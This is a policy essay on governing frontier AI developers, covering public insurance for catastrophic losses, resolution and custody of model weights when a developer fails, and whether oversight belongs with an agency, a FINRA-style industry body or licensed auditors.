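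Governments can also take on a company's risks by becoming part-owners. In June 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* said that a government with shares in AI companies would have a direct incentive to rescue them. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* put the proposed stake at 5 per cent, worth nearly $43 billion. If a stop order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, which would give the administration a reason to oppose the order.

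In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts if the AI boom collapses. Sacks refused while the industry was growing, when it was easy to do so. A minister would find it much harder if a developer's failure were about to cut hospitals off from services they rely on. A promise not to rescue the company is therefore believable only if its essential services can continue without it.

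## Public insurance and the orderly failure of a developer

A developer can also fail because it has caused more damage than it can pay for. Its victims would then compete with lenders and suppliers for whatever money was left, and someone would still have to guard its models. Governments already insure part of the losses from nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and they have special procedures for closing failed banks. Lawmakers could adapt both approaches, but neither fits AI easily.

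### Damage too large to pay for

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. If the developer has assets of $200 billion, a court cannot take more than that, so the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would lose money by adopting it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when, like this developer, it cannot pay the damages it would owe.

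The real gap is probably wider. Much of a developer's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make later, and a catastrophe would wipe out many of those profits. If the developer's assets fell to $50 billion, its expected loss would be only $5 million a year. Bigger fines would not narrow the gap, because they come out of the same assets.

Insurance could encourage the developer to buy the safeguard. An insurer that had to pay the full $1 trillion would charge at least $100 million a year without the safeguard, and could charge much less with it. But no private insurer could pay a claim that large.

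### What private insurers cover

Private cover for developers is tiny by comparison. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, cites an October 2025 Financial Times story that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but most of that money still comes from the developer.

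Insurers have also become less willing to cover businesses that use AI. More than 60 insurance groups asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from standard policies, and by April 2026 the regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but their highest limits are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

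One reason for their caution is that many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $10 million through an AI error. Its claims will average $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost never face more than about 20 claims in a year, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all the companies use one model and it fails for all of them together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a single year about once a century.

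Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars quoted by CSIS, think such worries "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never had to cover anything like $1 trillion. A bigger market would also not necessarily make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

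### Trout's public indemnity

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposed that the government act as the insurer. Developers alone would be liable for disasters, whether or not they had been negligent. Those training models above a compute threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover their liability. Because developers would pay in advance, they would bear the cost of the risk while they still had money. In the example above, a $100 million fee that was waived once the developer installed the safeguard would make the safeguard well worth buying.

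A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. It would survey experts regularly, perhaps once a year, to estimate the probabilities, and developers would have to take part. Trout would reward honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised by the economist Drazen Prelec. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

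Suppose experts are asked whether a disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The group predicts that 20 per cent will say yes, but 30 per cent do. "Yes" then scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, about 0.41, while "no" scores the logarithm of 70/80, about −0.13. People who hold an opinion usually think it is more widespread than other people do. Each expert can therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their real opinion is, and does best by reporting it.

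The method works without anyone finding out the true answer, so it suits events too rare for estimates to be checked. But it rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who share a mistaken belief will report it. It also works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so Trout suggests filling most of the survey with independent experts and perhaps ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. A developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger from its rivals' models. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

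Small absolute differences in the estimated probability of a disaster would produce large differences in the fee. For a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $10 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. A developer could ignore a $10 million fee, but a $1 billion fee might stop a smaller company from training at all.

Nuclear power offers some hope that people can estimate rare dangers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that by the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year. A government report at the time put it at 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of 95 reactors, the insurers' figure means one serious incident roughly every four years, and the government's means one every 210 years. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

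Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, takes this as a sign that insurers can price catastrophes despite having little data. But the insurers, unlike the experts in his survey, stood to lose money if they were wrong. Reactors also change far more slowly than AI models. He replies that testers can attack AI systems cheaply, which nobody can do with a reactor. Yet testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that an attack works less than once in 10,000 tries, and they would still not know the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

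The fee could also fail to reward caution. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators used to pay the government, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. His own fee would depend on the computing power used for training, so unless officials also adjusted it for each developer's safeguards, a careful company would pay the same as a careless one for a training run of the same size.

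### Compensation after an extreme catastrophe

The indemnity would be most useful for disasters that bankrupt a developer but leave the government able to pay. The US government could borrow $1 trillion, though taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof too if the disaster threatens human survival. Money could not compensate the dead, and the government might not survive to pay it.

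The fee could still act as a tax that discourages such risks, but setting it would require putting a price on everyone's life. American agencies often value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would call for a fee of $80 billion. A fee that large would amount to a ban based on a probability that nobody can measure. Lawmakers who want a ban would do better to enact one openly.

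Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed instead that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a danger too large to insure. The Hugging Face attack could be such a case. A developer would then pay while it was still solvent, and only after something had gone wrong. Trout objects that this would stretch American law on punitive damages, and that juries would guess at the larger risk. Trout's survey would also involve guessing, but the same guess would apply to every developer, and they would know the price in advance.

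### Fees for safety research

Trout wants to spend the fees on AI programmes that benefit the public, including safety research. Developers underinvest in this research because their rivals can use the results for free. Under quadratic financing, each developer would give money to the projects it chose, and the government would top up the ones with broad support. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing.

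Frontier developers could easily abuse this formula because there are so few of them. A developer with $4 million to spend could give $1 million to each of three friendly companies, have them donate it alongside its own remaining $1 million, and collect the $12 million. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against this. Developers might also favour research that makes their products more reliable over research that could show the products should not be released.

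Money spent on research is also not available for victims, although saving $100 million a year would take 10,000 years to build a $1 trillion fund. Lawmakers should still admit that the indemnity would be a promise to spend taxpayers' money, not an insurance fund.

### Nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks

The United States has two established programmes for losses that private insurers will not cover alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear operators pay before the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), private insurance pays the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The operators of all the large reactors then share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that can raise about $15 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that a surcharge of up to 5 per cent may follow, after which Congress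 decides whether to provide more relief.

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, private insurance would pay $500 million and the operators would owe $100 million for each reactor. Because every operator pays for the others' accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. But the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* acknowledges that the Act also caps operators' liability to encourage private investment. The pool of about $16 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster, so the judgment-proof problem remains for damage above the cap.

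Congress set up the terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the September 11 attacks. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and then 20 per cent of its remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $2 billion of losses would pay $560 million, and the government would pay $1.44 billion. If total losses are below a set level, the Treasury must recover some or all of the government's share through surcharges on later commercial policies.

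| | Trout's indemnity | Price-Anderson Act | Terrorism programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to pay | Government | Private insurer, up to $500 million | Private insurer, up to its deductible |
| Next to pay | Nobody | All large reactor operators | Government, with a 20 per cent share for the insurer |
| When private parties contribute | Before each training run | Through premiums before an accident and assessments after it | Through premiums before an attack and surcharges after it |
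| Losses above the limit | No limit specified | Congress decides | No federal payment above $100 billion a year |

The nuclear programme is the better starting point for AI because it makes the industry pay for its own accidents. Under the terrorism model, a surcharge could fall on businesses unconnected to the developer. A July 2026 report by insurers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and encourages moral hazard. According to CSIS, the report outlined a layered scheme for AI modelled on the nuclear programme, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

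AI has far fewer companies to share the bill. If six developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, almost 16 times the maximum for one reactor. They might owe it just as investors were pulling out of the whole industry. A law could reduce this risk by making developers put up part of the money in advance.

The law would also need to define an AI disaster. This is harder than defining a nuclear accident, which happens at a known place and time, because a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that use it in different ways. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed for years whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a public scheme for AI in areas such as health care and driverless cars. Public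 cover is harder to justify in those areas because private insurers could cover most accidents.

Each year, as part of the terrorism programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and makes insurers estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 exercise combines a plane crash into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI. The exercise would be cheap to copy, since they put the cost of the whole terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year. It estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and Trout needs both to set a fee. The cost estimate would still help officials decide how large an industry pool should be.

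### Resolution and living wills

Insurance pays victims, whereas resolution keeps a failed company's essential services running. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required large financial firms to write living wills, plans that explain how they could fail without damaging the financial system. Regulators who find a plan inadequate can restrict the firm and eventually make it sell parts of its business.

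*Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) cites a government study in which firms spent between $500,000 and $105 million a year preparing these plans. A small AI company could not justify that expense, but a developer whose models run in hospitals and government departments probably could.

In *Planning to fail*, Ruth Smith (2026), who heads resolution at the Bank of England, describes three ways to handle a failing bank. Officials can turn some of its debt into shares, so that lenders become owners and the bank keeps operating. They can transfer the bank to a buyer, or to a temporary public company called a bridge bank until they find a buyer. They can let a smaller bank go through a modified insolvency that protects depositors first.

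All three could work for a developer. Turning debt into shares would suit a company that has good products but has borrowed too much. A bridge company could run models that customers depend on. A start-up with few customers could go through insolvency with extra protection for its model weights.

### What a regulator would need

No frontier developer has yet gone through such a procedure, so the requirements have to come from banking and from the ways AI companies differ from banks. The most urgent requirement concerns custody of the model weights, which creditors may want to sell. Cloud companies may also hold copies, which they could delete if the developer stopped paying or claim as security for its debts. A living will should therefore list every copy and everyone who can access it. Once resolution begins, nobody should be able to copy, sell, publish or delete the weights without the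 regulator's approval.

Taking custody of the weights may not keep them secure if the people who protect them leave. Engineers at a failing company have other job offers and may doubt that they will be paid. The regulator would need the power to offer them bonuses to stay, and the law would have to rank their pay ahead of older debts. The regulator would also need money immediately. Suppose 200 security and safety staff cost $1 million each per year, and running models for essential customers costs $5 million a day. Ninety days would cost about $50 million for the staff and $450 million for the service. A developer could hold this $500 million in a protected account, which would be a modest sum for a company earning $60 billion a year.

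The regulator would need to know which customers, such as hospitals, could not switch to another provider quickly. Keeping one model running for them would cost less than keeping every product on sale. But if officials had suspended that model as dangerous, it should stay suspended during resolution, and these customers would need a fallback from another company.

Choosing the buyer would be harder than in banking. The highest bidder might be a foreign government's front company, a rival that would then dominate the market, or a firm with poor security. The United States can already block foreign purchases on national security grounds, but it would also need to check whether an American buyer could protect the model's weights. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, many states sued to stop it from selling customers' data without the customers' consent. The court eventually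 approved a sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder. A similar dispute over a dangerous model would leave its weights with a bankrupt company for months.

If no suitable buyer appeared, the regulator might have to lock the weights away or destroy them. Creditors would then lose money. British law compensates creditors who lose more in a bank's resolution than they would have lost in its insolvency. If AI law copied that rule unchanged, a creditor could argue that a careless bidder would have paid $5 billion for the weights and demand a share of that sum from the public. When estimating what creditors would have received in insolvency, the law should count only sales to buyers that the regulator would have approved.

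### Absorbing losses and replacing services

Banks also have to raise some of their funding from owners and long-term lenders, who absorb the losses if the bank fails. Regulators call this funding loss-absorbing capacity. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 from depositors, 12 from long-term lenders and 8 from its owners. If it loses 15, the owners lose their 8 and the lenders lose 7. The lenders' remaining 5 can become shares in a new bank, and the depositors lose nothing.

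Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, think this tool would not transfer directly to AI. Regulators can value a bank's assets, but AI depends on training data, weights and computing power. A developer overtaken by a rival could also lose most of its value within months, a loss no realistic cushion would absorb. They suggest that important AI providers should instead have to show that customers could genuinely replace them and that they have backup systems. Financial firms would face limits on how much they rely on a single provider.

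Their article is mainly about the financial system, and they consider job losses a bigger danger from AI, but their proposal fits hospitals as well as banks. Its weakness is that it depends on a backup provider having enough spare computing power to take on a failed rival's customers. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88 per cent of the business market for language models. If one of them failed, the other two might not be able to serve all its customers the next morning. Regulators could test whether backup providers have enough capacity by having large customers switch providers for a day.

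### Nationalising a failed developer

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government keep failed developers permanently. They would split each company in two, with its research going to a public laboratory and its computing becoming something like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff would earn civil service pay.

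Public ownership would settle who held the model weights and keep them away from a reckless buyer. It would create less moral hazard than a bailout, because investors would know they could lose everything. But if public ownership brought a pay cut, security staff would be more likely to leave just when the government needed them. The government would also own a company it was supposed to regulate, and a future administration could use the models for surveillance or propaganda.

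The paper's economic argument partly undermines its conclusion. According to the paper, the best models are largely interchangeable and free competitors are only a few months behind. If so, most customers could switch, and the government would not need to buy OpenAI to protect them. The argument for a public laboratory would then have to rest on the value of public research, which does not depend on whether OpenAI goes bankrupt. A bridge company would keep essential services running for a few months without committing taxpayers to fund the training of new models indefinitely.

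### The plans set aside in March 2023

This planning could be wasted if officials are too afraid to follow it when a developer fails. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a resolution plan in 2022. When it failed the following March, American authorities took it over and created a bridge bank, but at the same time they promised to protect every depositor, including those with balances above the insurance limit, and opened an emergency lending programme for other banks. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion.

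Swiss officials went further when customers fled Credit Suisse, whose emergency plan the financial regulator had approved a year earlier. They arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other giant bank, with about $108 billion of central bank support and a government guarantee against some losses. They also denied Credit Suisse's shareholders a vote and waived competition law.

Zhang gives two explanations. Resolution deals with one firm at a time, so it cannot calm a panic that has spread to others. Officials also avoid untested procedures during a crisis, when a mistake could cause a recession and powerful people are demanding a rescue. David Sacks, who later ruled out a bailout for AI companies, was among those calling for officials to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, although protecting depositors is different from rescuing shareholders. Zhang would let regulators practise on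 somewhat smaller firms, where a mistake would do less damage.

Resolution authorities reply that plans are useful even when officials choose another course. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, found that Swiss authorities could have carried out a resolution. Smith argues that no two failures are alike, so officials need several options and regular rehearsals. When Silicon Valley Bank's British arm failed, the Bank of England prepared both an insolvency and a transfer, then sold the business to HSBC for £1.

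Smith is defending her own institution's work, and "flexibility" can be a euphemism for a bailout. But the British sale supports her point about preparation. It also supports Zhang's point, because the British arm was much smaller than Credit Suisse and officials could take a risk with it. An AI regulator could learn from both points by handling its first failures at small developers. It could also run drills to measure how long a company takes to account for every copy of its weights.

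Officials might have more time with an AI developer, because it has no depositors. They would still be tempted to arrange a quick sale to the biggest rival, as the Swiss did, which would leave the market with even fewer developers. If a collapse in AI investment hit several developers at once, there might be no healthy rival to buy any of them. The regulator would then have to run several bridge companies at the same time, all competing for the same few security engineers.

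## Agency, industry body or licensed auditors

Someone needs legal authority to inspect or wind down AI developers and to halt their models. Lawmakers could give that authority to a government agency, to an industry body that an agency supervises, or to private auditors that an agency licenses. All three options include a public agency, so the choice is about how much of the testing, rule-writing and judging the agency's own staff should do.

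### A regulator advised by a separate institute

The British MPs and the Australian government both want a new regulator to work alongside their existing AI institutes. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the British regulator could require developers to have their safety claims independently verified. It could also pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already running. Information Age reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess models itself, and the regulator would penalise companies that refused to allow these assessments.

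The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not expect targeted regulation to be enough by itself. It also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

An institute that cannot punish anyone can be more open about what it doesn't know. In late November AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read the passage to MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. A regulator would have to be more guarded, because a developer appealing against an order could quote its doubts in court.

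AISI needs more than the companies' goodwill to get access to models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI acknowledged in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By 12 October, after weeks of talks with Washington and the developers, Britain's AI minister had announced in a speech that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). A British law against selling untested models would have given ministers more bargaining power, but the companies would still have had to choose between obeying it and doing what their own government wanted.

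France divided nuclear safety oversight in much the same way for about two decades. One body, IRSN, employed the experts who assessed reactors, and another, ASN, regulated the operators. IRSN published its opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from them. The government merged the two in January 2025, arguing that a single body would work more efficiently as the country prepared to build new reactors. Many of the experts objected that the merger would make their assessments less independent of regulatory decisions.

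The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also favours a single body. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants one AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Such a body could act on an alarming test result the same day without persuading another organisation, but it might be slow to notice evidence that its earlier orders were wrong.

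Keeping the institute separate from the regulator seems worthwhile if the law makes the regulator reply publicly to the institute's findings within days, and if the regulator has enough engineers to understand them. Australia has a further problem because its institute sits inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and a department that wants AI investment may not welcome unfavourable findings about a large investor's model.

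### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees about 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It is the best-known self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that is funded by its industry, supervised by a public agency, and able to set binding rules for its members.

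The agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. It can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

Most cases in which FINRA's staff accuse a firm of breaking a rule end in a settlement. If the firm contests the accusation, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can then appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

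### Thomas's industry body for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) adapts this structure to AI. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the industry body. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them, and companies that deploy open-weight models would answer directly to the agency.

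Members would elect some of the board's governors, and independent governors would outnumber these by two or three. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majority support from both groups, so that the industry would respect the people judging it. The agency could veto a candidate.

This gives the industry a lot of influence over its own overseers. Suppose the board has seven independent governors and five from industry. Three industry governors could block any candidate they thought too strict. If they kept two independent seats empty, each side would have five votes. Half a dozen AI developers could coordinate such blocking much more easily than FINRA's thousands of members. A statute could prevent it by letting the agency fill any seat left vacant for more than 60 days.

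Thomas expects an SRO to write only the rules its statute requires unless pressured to do more. He would therefore let the agency request a rule on a particular subject by a statutory deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agency could have requested a rule on isolating agents during tests.

American electricity regulation offers some evidence that deadlines work. In April 2013, attackers shot at a California substation and disabled 17 transformers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission waited until March 2014 to order a physical security standard from the industry's SRO. It gave the SRO 90 days, and the SRO delivered the standard in 77. The commission then took about six months to approve it, so the agency may need a deadline as well.

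The SRO's enforcement staff would examine everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models, including those meant only for internal use, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. A formal decision would follow only if they failed, and the developer could appeal it to the board, then the agency, then a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the agency would handle suspensions and large fines. The agency could also act against a developer directly if the SRO did nothing.

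Thomas thinks members will support enforcement because each wants its rivals watched. The same motive could lead them to support a weak case against a rival, so governors from competing companies should not vote on individual disputes.

He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and higher pay, but says it never does. American bank regulators come closer to this than he suggests, since several charge the banks they oversee and set their own pay scales, though they still pay far less than AI companies.

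### Plans from Google and the Treasury

Thomas first proposed an SRO in April 2026. In June Google published a plan for a similar body, which it called a FARO. In a personal essay in July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, under the Google proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

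Hassabis wants winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, on the board. Thomas would prefer governors who resemble activist investors, because they would question companies and settle disputes rather than design tests. His more serious criticism is that the proposals don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a result.

Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The White House Accord of September was much looser than this plan and included no agency to approve or enforce common rules.

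The SEC has more experience of overseeing SROs than any other agency, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would instead build a supervisor from the evaluation staff of CAISI, the American testing centre. The new body would be separate from NIST but stay in the Commerce Department.

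Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for stockbroking. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a frontier AI body's examinations soon would. Foreign spies would also target the body for its early access to every leading model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results the public sees, which only the developer sees and which the government classifies, because otherwise officials might gradually classify most results.

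### Why the government must approve private rules

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected to private parties making law for competitors whose interests might conflict with their own. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Under this limit, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can draft rules and help administer them, but the government must keep control.

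How much control a government agency must have over a private body that writes rules remains disputed. In 2020, Congress created a private body to write safety rules for horse racing and had the Federal Trade Commission supervise it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the commission had too little power over the rules because it could check only whether they were consistent with the statute. Congress responded within weeks by letting the commission change the rules.

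Thomas would give the AI supervisor a similar power, but he worries that politicians could use it to take over the SRO's work. He would therefore limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the statute and require it to give reasons that a court could review.

Private enforcement faces similar limits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm in an expedited case until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business almost at once, so a later ruling in its favor might have come too late. A court could treat an order to switch off a developer's main product the same way, which would leave an AI self-regulatory organization unable to act alone in an emergency.

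### Private regulators in competition

In 2020 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those that failed.

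Judging private regulators by results suits driverless cars better than catastrophic risks, because officials can count car accidents. Suppose the companies under a good private regulator have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a bad one have a 1-in-1,000 chance. Even the bad regulator's companies would have a 99 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe in ten years. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators by their methods, perhaps by repeating a sample of their tests, and would need some of the expertise it had hoped they would supply.

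California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a version of this idea into practice. As first drafted, it let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but it gave developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This defence was a strong incentive to take part, and it also meant that an accident victim might lose in court because of a certificate the developer had paid for.

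AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out legally required audits, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace but would not prove that they are competent.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which are a good way to check whether a company followed its own safety framework but share the weaknesses of any periodic inspection. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously, because a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date. Someone would still have to test the most capable models before release.

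### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If developers can try one auditor after another until one passes their model, a dangerous model is more likely to be approved, even if no auditor is corrupt. Suppose five licensed auditors each have a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a particular dangerous model. If the regulator assigns one of them, the model has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can try all five, and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A law could limit this by requiring developers to register each audit before it begins and report every result.

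Developers paying their own evaluators causes problems even when they don't shop around for them. Nguyen and colleagues compare these developers to the companies that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would use industry money for shared testing equipment, but not to fund whoever defines "safe". They would leave evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

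A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

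An AI regulator could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree in good faith. There may also be too few qualified auditors for the threat of losing a licence to be credible, since a government with only three competent AI auditors would hesitate to close one. Accounting has a similar shortage: after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the world's largest companies had only four big accounting networks to choose from.

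### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the best-known example of delegated safety work failing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft design on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing managed its own unit of these employees, who owed a duty to the FAA but drew their salaries from Boeing.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency had failed to oversee the company properly. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work said they felt undue pressure.

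The FAA delegated so much certification work partly because it lacked the staff and money to do it all. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

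The comparison is imperfect because licensed AI auditors would not be the developer's employees, but an auditor that earned half its income from one developer might feel much the same pressure. Thomas's design also includes safety officers appointed by the developers themselves, which is closer to Boeing's unit. These officers might need a licence from the SRO to sign off evaluations. A licence that moved with them to their next job would give them some independence, and they could contact the SRO's board directly. They should supplement outside testing rather than replace it.

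The FAA's excuse for delegating oversight, that it lacks the staff, is also weaker for AI, because a public agency could supervise the few frontier developers with a small fraction of the FAA's workforce.

### One disputed model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 10 February, testers report that the model broke into a simulated hospital network in 6 of 50 attempts. The developer replies that the simulation lacked defences that real hospitals have, and that its classifier would block customers' requests for such attacks. Both sides may be partly right, and there is no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

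Under the British committee's plan, AISI would give its evidence to the regulator, which might hear the developer's reply and decide within ten days. The regulator could delay the release while the testers repeated the experiment with better defences. The committee wanted a right of challenge, and the developer could probably ask a court or tribunal to overturn the order. If the regulator let the release go ahead, a patients' group could seek judicial review. The judge would consider whether the decision was lawful and rational, but would not rule on whether the model was safe.

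In Thomas's SRO, the developer could not deploy the model until it passed, so arguing would delay its release. The developer would probably agree within a few weeks to run more tests or strengthen the classifier. If it refused, it could go through a formal decision and three appeals, but these might take longer than the model stayed competitive. A settlement would be quick, but outsiders might never learn why the SRO had accepted it and would have no obvious way to appeal.

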